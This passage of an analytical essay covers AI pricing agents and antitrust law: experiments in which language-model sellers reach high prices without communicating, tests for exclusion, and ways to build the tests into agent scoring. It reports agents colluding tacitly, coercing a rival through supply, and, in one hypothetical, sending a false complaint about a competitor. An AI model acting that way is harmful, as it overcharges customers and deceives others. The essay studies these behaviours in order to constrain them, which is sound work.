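The high prices also depended on the programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs without further training, a price-based version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, followed by a partial recovery after the new partners had trained together for tens of thousands of rounds. A vending operator that changed its price once a day would need 27 years to complete 10,000 rounds.

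The number of available prices mattered too. When the programs could choose among 200 prices instead of the original 15, with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Real vending prices can be set to the cent, so such programs would probably be less able to keep prices up at A and B's site than they were in the original experiment.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in the same kind of market and told each, in ordinary language, to maximize long-run profit. Each model received all past prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. The instructions didn't mention retaliation or price wars, and nothing indicated to either model that its rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above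 the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 update reports the same result with the much newer GPT-5.2.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected profits. One set repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another stated that a lower price could sell more units. Prices were too high under both, but profits came close to the monopoly level under the first. This fits the calculation for A and B, where more weight on the future makes a high price easier to keep.

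Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their prices. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's reasoning with text from another session that advised avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then charged substantially more, so the advice helped keep prices up even if no price war would have followed.

Whether prices stay high also depends on how the deployer connects the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the sellers offered identical goods and buyers always chose the cheapest. Agents that saw every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each round could keep prices high when they played each other. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, how often to charge each price. Those agents moved toward the competitive price. An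 operator might pick the second setup just to save money on model calls, and customers would benefit from lower prices.

Conventional learning programs mostly ended near the competitive price in that market. The main exception was a method called UCB, which gives extra credit to prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB programs playing each other stayed near the highest allowed price.

### Unequal sellers and mixed models

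Most of these experiments paired identical sellers. Keppo and colleagues also tested sellers that differed in patience or in access to price data, all running on an open DeepSeek model. Two patient sellers, told to give the next round's profit a weight of 0.95, charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one of the two weighed only the current round's profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When both were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it.

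Differences in the sellers' goals and data reduce the harm but don't remove it. In theory, an impatient seller should always undercut, which should bring the price down to the competitive level of $1.47. Prices were lower, as predicted, but in a typical run the patient seller still charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added, with prices 36% above the competitive price for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they use the competitive price for two sellers in every case, and more sellers would normally compete the price down further. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses the same demand formula and puts the competitive price for four sellers at $1.33. The four agents' average price of $1.63 was about 23% above that. This was less than the $1.80 that two sellers charged, but the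 percentage increase over the competitive price was about the same. For five sellers, the formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, which puts the agents' price about 15% above it. Adding sellers did slow the agents down, and the five never settled on a price.

Lee's own experiment put four sellers in each market and varied the models they ran on. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek model, all small and cheap, with little or no reasoning. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

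| Models running the four sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Games that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers are a real example of the $3.50 problem. Their index suggests fierce competition, but their prices were well above what a monopolist would charge. Some Gemini sellers made a similar mistake. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 Gemini-only games, all four sellers stayed there. These sellers described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although they earned less than half the competitive profit.

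The table also shows why a regulator shouldn't count on variety among AI vendors. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but the market split between Gemini and Claude had higher profits than a market with either model alone. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall.

In the mixed markets, Gemini sellers kept the price up, but DeepSeek sellers priced about six cents lower, took more of the customers and earned more. A penalty based on profits would therefore fall mainly on the DeepSeek sellers, while a penalty for leading prices upward would fall on the Gemini sellers.

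### Is anyone punishing?

Lee's sellers rarely retaliated. When a rival newly undercut them after the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers cut their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Lee counted any undercut of at least a cent, so these figures are weak evidence of how the sellers would have responded to a large one.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this directly. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compare its rival's prices in the copy and the original. They measure the rival's response as a fraction of the cut, so a response of 1 matches it fully. A rival interested only in current profit would also lower its price, by about 0.37 of the cut in their main test of GPT-5.2, so only a larger response is a sign of punishment.

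GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine language models setting prices from a prompt alone that punished a rival's price cut. It matched the cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment from a statistical link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same link in a model told to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish a rival.

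They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. It learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one when it played against copies of itself. It learned to keep the price at the monopoly level against a rival that always copied the model's last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting it.

Tran and Yu then paired the agents trained against the copying rival with copies of themselves, and did the same with the agents trained against the undercutter. Both kinds of pair could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first kind, a seller would have profited from cutting its price by 10%, because the other seller ignored the cut. In the second kind, the same cut lost money, but in only four of nine training runs. An observer who saw only prices and profits couldn't have told the two kinds apart.

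The evidence from real businesses has the same limit. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on German gas stations with a single local competitor. Margins rose after both competitors had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how.

For a developer, these results mean that telling an agent not to retaliate would break some high-price arrangements and leave many others alone.

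### Turner and Posner

The best-known argument for leaving tacit collusion alone comes from the law professor Donald Turner, in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). A seller with few rivals can't avoid thinking about how they will respond to its prices. If a court found B guilty of keeping its price at $2.50, it would have to tell B what to do instead. It could order B to ignore A's price, which no sensible manager could do, or it could set a price itself, which would mean regulating the vending business.

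Richard Posner disagreed in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969), arguing that nothing forces sellers to keep prices up. In his view, when seller A raises its price hoping that seller B will follow, and B does, this is something like an offer and an acceptance. He argued that a large enough penalty would persuade them to compete.

Posner later became a federal judge and applied law that was closer to Turner's view. In a 2010 ruling on text-message prices, which Harrington quotes, he wrote that section 1 of the Sherman Act "does not require sellers to compete" and forbids only agreements not to compete. When the case returned in 2015, he asked how a seller would choose its price if tacit collusion were illegal, and whether it would have to prove it was only covering its costs. Harrington observes that plaintiffs who win have almost always shown that the firms communicated.

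Turner's objection is weaker for software, because a developer can keep B's price out of an agent's input, while a manager can't forget it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were lower when one seller couldn't see its rival's prices. In a typical run, though, that seller stayed at $1.60 while its rival charged $1.55, and both were above the competitive price. Suppose both machines charge $2.50 and B cuts its price to $2.49. If A's agent can't see the cut, it may stay at $2.50, and B then has no reason to go lower. Hiding prices can therefore weaken competition as well as collusion.

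### Banning the threat

Harrington proposes to ban certain pricing strategies instead of communication between competitors. Courts look for messages because they can't see the pricing strategy in a manager's head, but investigators can study a program's strategy by reading its code, or by feeding it prices and watching what it charges. His proposal would make it illegal to use a pricing program with certain properties, even if no one intended to collude. Researchers would identify those properties by simulating markets and looking for features that programs have when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive.

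The obvious property to ban is punishment, and the instruction might be "Do not respond to a rival's price cut by cutting your own price to punish it." A developer can't read a language model's strategy, because it has no fixed one, but could use Tran and Yu's copied markets to check how the model responds to a rival's price cut.

But ordinary competition can look the same. Suppose both machines charge $2.50, and B finds a cheaper supplier and drops to $2.20. A's most profitable response is $2.19, since it would otherwise sell almost nothing. A has cut its price by slightly more than B did, just as a punisher would. Tran and Yu could tell punishment from competition because buyers in their market didn't all switch to the cheapest seller, so a competitive seller followed only part of a cut. At A and B's site, a ban on matching a cut in full would forbid a price cut that customers want.

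A narrower ban would cover only price cuts deeper than A's own profit requires. If B charges $2.20 and A drops to $1.60, A earns 10 cents a bottle when it could have earned 69 cents by charging $2.19. A cut that deep is hard to explain except as punishment. But this ban still permits price matching, which can be enough to keep the price at $2.50.

Suppose B uses a simple program that copies A's price within a minute. If A cuts its price to $2.20, B's price falls to $2.20 too, and they split perhaps 75 bottles a day. Each makes $26.25, less than the $30 it made before, so A leaves its price at $2.50. A would do this even if it cared only about today's profit, because the cut takes no customers from B and A's share of the extra sales doesn't make up for the lower margin. B's program can't learn or plan, and B could advertise it as a promise to match any lower price.

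A rule could let B match price cuts but not increases. That would stop B from following A up to $2.50, but it wouldn't bring prices down if both were already there. The harm comes from B choosing to stay at $2.50 when it could take A's customers by charging less.

### Looking for missed profit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, proposes another test for that choice. It would audit a seller's records for regret, the extra profit the seller would have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that is competing should have little regret, because it would already have taken the extra profit.

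Suppose both machines charge $2.50 for 100 days and A makes $3,000. If A had charged $2.49 while B stayed at $2.50, it would have made $5,940, so its regret is $2,940. At $1.80, its regret is zero because no other price would have earned more. The audit needs no evidence of messages, threats or intent. It would also catch the GPT sellers that charged more than a monopolist, because they could have earned more by charging less.

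Much lawful conduct passes the audit. A seller that matches a rival's price of $1.80 passes. A seller that owns the only machine in a remote factory and charges $2.50 because no other price would earn more also passes. Like American law, the audit allows a monopolist to charge a monopoly price.

The result of the audit depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. In a weak version of the test, the auditor checks whether one fixed price would have earned more over the whole period than the prices the seller actually charged. In a stricter version, the auditor takes each price the seller used and checks whether another would have earned more on those days. *How language model agents reshape price competition* notes that sellers can pass the weak version and still keep prices high, even when buyers always choose the cheapest seller. Two sellers that pass the strict version in that market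 can earn almost nothing above cost. Hartline and colleagues use a strict version.

A could try to pass by exaggerating its costs, because undercutting is less attractive when each bottle earns less. But charging $2.50 is more profitable than charging $2.49 only if a bottle costs A at least $2.48, and an invoice for $1.50 would disprove that.

The same idea gives an agent a rule to apply before it sets a price: "Never charge more than the price that would earn the most if your rivals kept their current prices." When B charges $2.50, A's limit is $2.49. B's limit is then $2.48, and the two prices keep falling until they reach $1.80. The rule tells A to ignore how B will respond. An agent can follow such an order, though Turner thought no manager could.

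Some evidence suggests that this would work even if only a few firms did it. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) simulated markets in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Firms run by language models held back production and kept prices high. When the researchers made the few largest firms choose the most profitable output given what the market had just done, prices returned to the competitive level. But a formula set those firms' output, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would follow the same rule.

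The limit would cost the deployer money. If A's agent follows it, A makes about $60 on the first day, but its earnings then drift toward $15 a day instead of staying at $30. B gains no advantage, though, since A can match any price B sets. The limit allows introductory discounts because it sets no minimum. Preventing prices low enough to drive B out of business would require a separate rule.

To apply the limit, the agent needs an estimate of what other prices would earn. An agent that has charged $2.50 for a year has no data on how many bottles it would sell at $2.40, so the developer should have it try nearby prices regularly. These trials would help even where no seller is punishing another for cutting prices. The Q-learning programs kept their prices high because they had stopped trying alternatives.

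An agent could still follow the limit but keep prices high by lowering them slowly. If the two operators take turns cutting a cent, they need 70 cuts to get from $2.50 to $1.80, which takes almost six years at one cut a month. The agent should therefore have to lower its price as quickly as it would raise it after a cost increase.

### Telling an agent not to collude

Telling the agent in its prompt not to collude would be simpler, but it can push prices well below the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers without the instruction charged 57% more than the competitive price of $1.47. With the instruction, they charged about $1.04 for units that cost them $1.00. At the vending site, a similar drop would cut the margin from 30 cents a bottle to about 3. Customers would pay less, but few deployers would keep an agent that gave up nine-tenths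 of an ordinary competitive margin.

*Institutional AI* (2026) reports the opposite problem. According to Lee's summary, a ban written into the prompt didn't reduce collusion in markets where language models chose quantities, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. The two results come from different models and markets, so they don't contradict each other. Still, a developer can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will have the intended effect.

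Part of the problem may be that "don't collude" doesn't specify what an agent should charge. Keppo and colleagues told their sellers what to avoid and left them to choose their own prices. A limit tied to the rival's current price is more specific. It gives $2.49 when B charges $2.50, and $1.80, not $1.53, when B charges $1.80.

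## Telling exclusion from competition when one firm acts alone

A maximum price doesn't stop a commercial agent from charging too little. A could sell bottles at a loss until B gave up and moved its machine, and then raise the price. A wouldn't need anyone's agreement to do this, so only section 2 of the Sherman Act could apply.

That section requires both monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of getting it, and exclusionary conduct, which weakens rivals by means other than offering buyers a better deal. Courts have struggled for decades to turn that idea into a test. The U.S. Department of Justice compared five proposals in a 2008 report, since withdrawn, and concluded that none worked well in every situation.

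### Why beating a rival looks like excluding it

Price fixing usually leaves a trace because the rivals have to communicate, but exclusion by a single firm may leave none. Almost anything that helps A sell more bottles also hurts B. *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail* (2007) points out that a firm excludes its rivals from some sales whenever it lowers its price or improves its product, and that forbidding either would be perverse.

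Suppose B's sales fall from 50 bottles a day to 10. B's owner can't tell from the drop alone whether A has installed a better machine, is selling at a loss, or has lied about B to the building manager. Even a judge who knows what A did may find the effects mixed. A price cut saves buyers money today, but it may also drive out the competitor that would have kept prices low next year.

The *Grinnell* definition doesn't settle such cases, since an agent could describe selling at a loss as business acumen.

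### Monopoly power

American courts usually infer monopoly power, the lasting ability to raise prices or shut out rivals, from a dominant share of a market that newcomers find hard to enter. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. Newcomers also faced a barrier to entry, because most people wanted the system with the most programs and most developers wrote programs for the system with the most users.

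If B leaves, A makes every vending sale at the site. But if a third operator, C, can bring in a machine the following week, A can't charge $2.50 for long. A has monopoly power only if something keeps C out, such as a long exclusive lease.

An agent often cannot tell whether its deployer has monopoly power, so a developer should decide which rules depend on monopoly power. A false complaint about B's machine doesn't help buyers, regardless of A's market share, so no agent should send one. Selling at a loss for a few days or declining to supply a competitor is usually harmless when the seller is small. Rules against those acts could apply only once the deployer reaches a certain share of sales.

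### Two tests based on profit

The profit-sacrifice and no-economic-sense tests both identify conduct that costs a firm money unless it weakens a rival. Let *N*(*x*) be the profit A would make from an act *x* if B stayed at the site and kept competing as before.

The economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed a profit-sacrifice test in 1981. They were concerned with a firm that gives up profit it could earn with its rival still in business, in order to drive the rival out and collect a monopoly profit afterward. The test condemns an act that tends to exclude B when

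*N*(*x*) < *N*(*y*)

where *y* is the most profitable thing A could have done that would exclude B less.

Gregory Werden, an economist at the Justice Department, defended the no-economic-sense test in 2006. It condemns conduct that would not pay except by eliminating competition. In its simplest version, that means an act that tends to exclude B and for which

*N*(*x*) < 0

The act has to make some money with B still there, but it doesn't have to be A's most profitable option. The U.S. Department of Justice also describes a version that compares the act with what the firm would otherwise have done. That version is much like the profit-sacrifice test.

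Bottles cost $1.50 and B charges $1.80. A's most profitable price is also $1.80, which earns it $15 a day. If A charges $1.60 and sells 110 bottles, it makes $11 a day. That price fails the profit-sacrifice test, because $11 is less than $15, but passes the no-economic-sense test, because A still makes money. If A charges $1.30 and sells 130 bottles, it loses $26 a day and fails both tests.

Critics consider the profit-sacrifice test too strict. Almost every large investment lowers profit now in the hope of taking customers from rivals later, so a court applying the test could condemn a new factory. Plaintiffs could also look back and invent a more profitable plan that the firm had never thought of.

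The no-economic-sense test has the opposite weakness. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that the test could protect conduct that enormously harmed competition if the conduct also earned $1 in some other way.

Neither test works well for exclusive contracts. Suppose the building's owner invites bids to be the only vending operator, and A wins by offering $10 a day in rent. A expects to recover the rent from customers who would otherwise have bought from B. If we assume that B stays, the $10 looks wasted, so A's bid fails the no-economic-sense test. B's bid would fail for the same reason, even though competing for the contract may be good for the building and its tenants.

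Supporters of the two tests argue that a firm can apply them before it acts, as an agent would have to.

### Equally efficient rivals and the Microsoft steps

Under Richard Posner's test, the plaintiff has to show that the conduct would probably exclude a competitor at least as efficient as the defendant. The defendant can then try to prove that the conduct is efficient on balance.

B pays $1.50 a bottle, just as A does, so it could match a price of $1.60 and still make money, but it would lose money matching $1.30. If A found a supplier charging $1.20, though, it could sell at $1.30 and drive B out lawfully, because B would be the less efficient seller. A's agent knows A's costs, so it can use them to run this test.

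The test doesn't protect a less efficient rival, even though such a rival can help buyers. If A pays $1.20 a bottle and charges $2.50, a newcomer that pays $1.50 could still bring the price down to $1.80. The test is also hard to apply to conduct other than pricing. If A sells drinks and snacks together, it isn't clear whether a seller that handles only drinks counts as equally efficient.

In *Microsoft*, the appeals court focused on the effects of the conduct. The plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed the competitive process and thereby consumers. The monopolist can then offer a genuine competitive justification. If the plaintiff can't rebut it, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

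Microsoft's treatment of Java shows how these steps can lead to different results for two acts by the same firm. Programs written in Java could run on many operating systems, which threatened the advantage Windows had from its large stock of programs. Microsoft made its own version of Java, which ran programs faster on Windows but was incompatible with the original, and the court allowed this. But Microsoft also misled developers, who used its Java tools without realizing that the resulting programs might work properly only on Windows. Microsoft offered no competitive reason for the deception, so the court condemned it without having to weigh competitive harm against benefit.

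Courts rarely get as far as weighing harm against benefit. One participant in the U.S. Department of Justice's hearings said no court had ever written an opinion that listed the harms and efficiencies and then chose between them. An agent that tried to weigh them would need the same customer data that it lacks under the rule of reason.

The department preferred a fifth test for conduct that has no specific rule. Under this test, conduct would be unlawful only if its harm to competition were substantially greater than its benefits. Close cases would therefore be lawful, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference is substantial. One commentator asked whether a 55 to 45 balance of harm over benefits would be enough.

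### Selling at a loss until B leaves

American law has a specific rule for predatory pricing. Suppose A cuts its price to $1.30 for 60 days and sells 130 bottles a day, while B sells almost nothing. A loses $26 a day instead of making $15, so the price cut costs it $41 a day, or $2,460 in all. B then removes its machine. A raises its price to $2.50, sells 60 bottles a day and makes $60 a day. That is $45 a day more than before the price cut, so A recovers the $2,460 in about 55 days.

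In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court set two requirements for a predatory pricing claim. The price must be below an appropriate measure of the seller's own cost. Under section 2, the seller must also have a dangerous probability of recouping its losses through higher prices later, including the time value of the money it invested.

A's price of $1.30 is below its cost of $1.50, and recoupment looks likely if nobody replaces B. Even at 10% interest a year, the money A has tied up would cost it only about $39, which one more day at $2.50 would cover.

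The answer changes if C can install a machine 30 days after B leaves and bring the price back to $1.80. A will have recovered only $1,350 and will be $1,110 worse off than if it had never cut its price. A would then probably win in court, even though it drove B out by selling at a loss.

The Court had a good reason to require recoupment, since buyers gain from predatory pricing that fails. Buyers at the site gain about $57 a day while bottles cost $1.30, and lose about $56 a day once the price rises to $2.50. These figures assume that sales change steadily between the three prices, and they include the value of the drinks people buy or give up. Buyers are worse off overall only if A keeps its price at $2.50 for more than about 62 days, a week longer than A needs to recover its own losses.

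The Court also held that a firm isn't liable for prices above its cost, even when they hurt a rival, because courts can't reliably tell harmful low prices from ordinary price cutting. "An act of pure malice" toward a competitor isn't enough to violate federal antitrust law either.

In *Brooke Group*, Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, argued that Brown & Williamson had undercut it to make it raise its prices rather than to put it out of business. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial judge tripled under antitrust law and then threw out. The Supreme Court also ruled against Liggett. Brown & Williamson had only 11% to 12% of the cigarette market, so to recover each $1 it spent, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profits, with the other $8 going to competitors.

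A could try the same strategy against B. After 60 days at $1.30, A raises its price to $2.50, and B raises its price too because it doesn't want another price war. A then makes $30 a day, $15 more than at the start, and recovers its losses in 164 days.

The Court called unspoken cooperation among rivals the least likely way to recoup losses, because firms easily misread each other's signals. That view was reasonable for cigarette companies in 1993 but is less convincing for language models. In experiments, these models have reached high prices without exchanging messages, although few of them punished rivals for cutting prices.

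Predation can also be cheaper for a firm that competes with its rival at many sites. If A and B compete at ten similar sites, A might sell at a loss at only one of them. If B's owner sees this as a warning and leaves all ten, A makes an extra $450 a day and recovers the $2,460 in under six days. An agent that looked for recoupment only at the site where it cut its price would miss most of the gain.

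### A better machine and a false complaint

A could also drive B out with a better machine. Suppose it spends $2,400 on one that keeps drinks colder and takes cards. At the same price of $1.80, A now sells 85 bottles a day and makes $25.50, which is $10.50 more than before. B is left with 25 sales a day and gives up the site.

If B had stayed, the machine would have paid for itself in about 229 days, so it passes the no-economic-sense test if it lasts a year. The result of the profit-sacrifice test depends on the period measured. Over the first 60 days, A earns an extra $630 on an investment of $2,400, which looks like a sacrifice. A developer who used this test with a short period would teach the agent to avoid improvements that take longer to pay for themselves.

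Now suppose that A's agent falsely tells the building manager that B's machine leaks. The message costs a cent to write. The manager removes the machine, A charges $2.50, and A's profit rises from $15 to $60 a day.

The message fails both profit tests only because sending it costs a cent. If the manager gives tenants a $5 credit for reporting faults, the message makes money even if B's machine stays, so it passes both tests. Without the credit, a truthful report that B is selling spoiled milk also fails both tests, because it costs a cent and brings in nothing unless B loses sales.

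| What A does | Profit sacrifice | No economic sense | Equally efficient rival | *Microsoft* steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges $1.30 until B leaves | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on how long A can charge $2.50 |
| Charges $1.60 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Buys the better machine | Depends on the period | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reports a false leak | Fails by a cent | Fails by a cent | Fails | Fails |
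| Reports a false leak and gets the $5 credit | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Truthfully reports spoiled milk | Fails by a cent | Fails by a cent | Passes | Passes |

The table assumes that A has monopoly power and applies the *Microsoft* steps. An American court would instead apply the *Brooke Group* requirements to a price cut.

The profit tests do badly on complaints because a false one costs so little to make. A complaint should be judged by whether it is true, which an agent can usually check more easily than it can estimate what B would have sold next year. The agent should be instructed to report only what it has evidence for and to include that evidence.

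### Refusing to supply a rival

American firms are generally free to refuse to deal with a competitor. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and its rival Highlands owned the fourth. For years the two had sold a joint ticket for all four mountains. The larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands.

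In *Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of section 2 liability. Federal law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and the plaintiff claimed that Verizon had deliberately served them badly. The Court found no antitrust violation. The ski company in *Aspen Skiing* had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, which suggested a "willingness to forsake short-term profits to achieve an anticompetitive end". Verizon had never chosen to deal with its rivals, so its reluctance to serve them revealed little about its motives.

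Suppose A buys bottles for $1.40 and resells 50 a day to B for $1.45, making $2.50 a day. If A stops selling to B, it gives up that income. This looks like *Aspen*, at least if A has monopoly power and B has no other supplier. If B can get bottles elsewhere for $1.50, it will probably survive, and the refusal does little harm.

*Trinko* may discourage firms from cooperating with rivals. If A never sells B a bottle, it runs almost no legal risk, but if A starts selling and then stops, a court may ask why it stopped. An agent that learned this distinction might refuse every rival's first order, and buyers would lose the benefit of B's lower costs.

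Under the jury instruction in *Aspen*, a refusal is lawful if the firm has "valid business reasons", and the U.S. Department of Justice complains that commentators draw opposite conclusions from that instruction. An agent can use a more specific test by asking whether it would refuse the same order from a customer that doesn't compete with it, such as a school cafeteria. If A refuses B because B hasn't paid, A would also refuse a cafeteria that hadn't paid. If A would sell the cafeteria 50 bottles at $1.45 but refuses B the same order, the likely reason is that B sells drinks next to A's machine.

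### Supply in return for a higher price

A may gain more by using its supply to control B's price, as some agents in Andon Labs' simulations tried to do. Suppose A says it will keep selling to B only if B charges customers at least $2.50. If B agrees, both machines can charge $2.50. Since A pays $1.40 a bottle, its retail profit rises from $20 to $33 a day.

B hasn't left the market, so a test that counts only gains from a rival's exit will miss this threat. Liggett's theory in *Brooke Group* raises the same problem. The calculation of *N*(*x*) therefore has to assume that B keeps competing as before, not just that it stays in the market. With B's price held at $1.80, the threat brings A nothing and puts $2.50 a day of wholesale profit at risk, so it fails the no-economic-sense test.

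The cafeteria comparison gives the same answer. A has no reason to care what a school across town charges for a bottle.

### The European approach

EU law puts more limits on what a dominant firm may do alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe "competition on the merits" as normal competition based on performance, which generally brings buyers lower prices, better quality and more choice. Such competition may drive less efficient rivals out of business. But a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition, so it may have to avoid practices that are lawful for smaller firms.

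A firm that has held at least half of a market for a sustained period is usually dominant, while one with less than 40% usually isn't. The dominant position must also cover a substantial part of the EU's internal market. A deployer with a single vending site wouldn't meet that requirement, but one with machines across a whole region might.

The Commission generally asks whether the dominant firm's conduct departed from competition on the merits and whether it was capable of excluding rivals. It doesn't have to show that the conduct actually excluded them. It treats misleading a public authority as a strong sign that a firm isn't competing on the merits. A false report to a health inspector would count as misleading an authority, even if it cost the firm nothing to file.

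The Commission skips the usual two-part analysis for conduct that is harmful by its very nature, for instance because the firm's only economic interest in it is to restrict competition. This resembles the no-economic-sense test. One of the Commission's examples is dismantling infrastructure that a competitor relies on, and it cites a case in which Lithuania's state railway removed a stretch of track. Unplugging B's machine would be the same kind of conduct on a smaller scale. But conduct that makes economic sense, and so passes the test, can still be an abuse under EU law.

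EU law also treats predatory pricing more strictly than *Brooke Group* does. The European Commission compares a dominant firm's price with two measures of cost. Average variable cost covers expenses that rise with the number of units, such as A's $1.50 a bottle. Average total cost adds fixed expenses, such as rent for the site. A price below average variable cost is predatory. A price between the two measures is predatory only if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. A price above average total cost is never predatory.

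The Commission doesn't have to show that the firm could recoup its losses. If A were dominant, its price of $1.30 would be illegal even if C was sure to arrive in 30 days. This makes the European rule easier for an agent to follow, because the agent can compare a price with its own costs but can't easily predict when C will arrive. But the rule also blocks some price cuts that would leave buyers better off.

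A simple floor at $1.50 would also stop A from clearing old stock. If A has 40 bottles of milk that expire tomorrow, selling them for $1 is better than throwing them away. The Commission accepts that a dominant firm may need to sell excess and obsolete stock below cost. It also sometimes uses average avoidable cost, which counts only what the firm would have saved by not making the sales. A has already paid for the milk and can't return it, so its avoidable cost is close to zero. But a dominant A can't excuse a predatory price by showing that B charges the same.

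The Commission treats a refusal to supply differently depending on whether the firm developed the input only for itself or already sells it to others. A dominant firm may usually refuse to supply an input it developed only for itself, unless a rival can't compete without it and the refusal would eliminate all effective competition from that rival. Cutting off an existing customer that competes with the firm can be an abuse under less demanding conditions, provided the customer follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. A's sales to B would fall under this stricter treatment, as they might under *Aspen*, but the Commission wouldn't have to prove that A gave up profit.

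According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026), the Commission adopted the guidelines on September 3, 2026, and withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities. The guidelines don't bind national courts, and the EU's own courts can interpret Article 102 differently.

White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes a compromise in which the Commission relied less on presumptions of harm than in its 2024 draft but didn't return to the more economic approach of its earlier guidance. The law firm Freshfields thinks the Commission still emphasizes the court decisions that make enforcement easier, particularly in how it treats the equally efficient competitor. On that point, the Commission can cite a July 2026 ruling about Google's Android system, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that comparing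 the conduct's effects on such a competitor would have made no sense in that case.

Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission keeps considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. That discretion is a serious problem for a specification. An agent learns little more from "compete on the merits" than from *Grinnell*. The Commission's specific rules on costs, existing customers and misleading statements are much more useful.

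### Scoring an agent as if its rivals had stayed

A developer could build the no-economic-sense test into what an agent is trained to maximize. Developers normally score an agent on its actual profit during training, but they could instead give it no credit for gains that come from driving out or weakening a rival.

If A cuts its price for 60 days and then charges $2.50 for a year, its actual profit is $20,340, compared with $6,375 if it charges $1.80 throughout. An agent scored on actual profit will learn to cut the price. Under the new score, the developer credits A with only $15 a day for that year, which is what it would have made if B had stayed. The plan is then worth $3,915, which is $2,460 less than charging $1.80 throughout.

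A developer could also use the test as a filter, rejecting any plan that would lose money if B stayed and letting the agent choose the most profitable of the remaining plans. But the agent could then charge $1.60. B would make only about $5.50 a day if it matched that price, so it might move its machine somewhere better. The agent would give up $4 a day while it waited and make $60 a day once B had gone. American law would probably allow this, since $1.60 is above cost.

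Scoring the agent on *N*(*x*) removes its reason to cut the price to drive B out. If B is assumed to stay, charging $1.80 earns $15 and charging $1.60 earns $11, so the agent chooses $1.80. This score in effect turns the no-economic-sense test into the profit-sacrifice test, because the agent looks for the act with the highest *N*, not just any act with *N* above zero.

The usual objections to the profit-sacrifice test are weaker for an AI agent, because it compares its options in advance and loses only part of its score if it guesses wrong, whereas a court has to second-guess a manager long after the decision and may impose triple damages. The agent would still buy the $2,400 machine if the developer counted the profits over the machine's whole life. But it wouldn't buy a machine that was worth the price only if B left, so buyers would miss some improvements.

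### Who works out what would have happened

In a simulated market, the developer can calculate *N*(*x*) by rerunning the market with B fixed in place. B should keep competing in the rerun, with the same access to supplies, so that the agent gets no credit for intimidating B into raising its price or for leaving B's machine empty.

The developer also has to decide how to score A's agent after B leaves. Suppose B's owner retires for reasons unrelated to A. If the developer keeps scoring A as though B were still selling 50 bottles a day, the agent has no reason to stock drinks for B's former customers. It is better to score each decision using the rivals present when the agent made it. The developer would score the cut to $1.30 as if B would stay forever. After B left, it would score stock and price decisions using the market as it was at that time.

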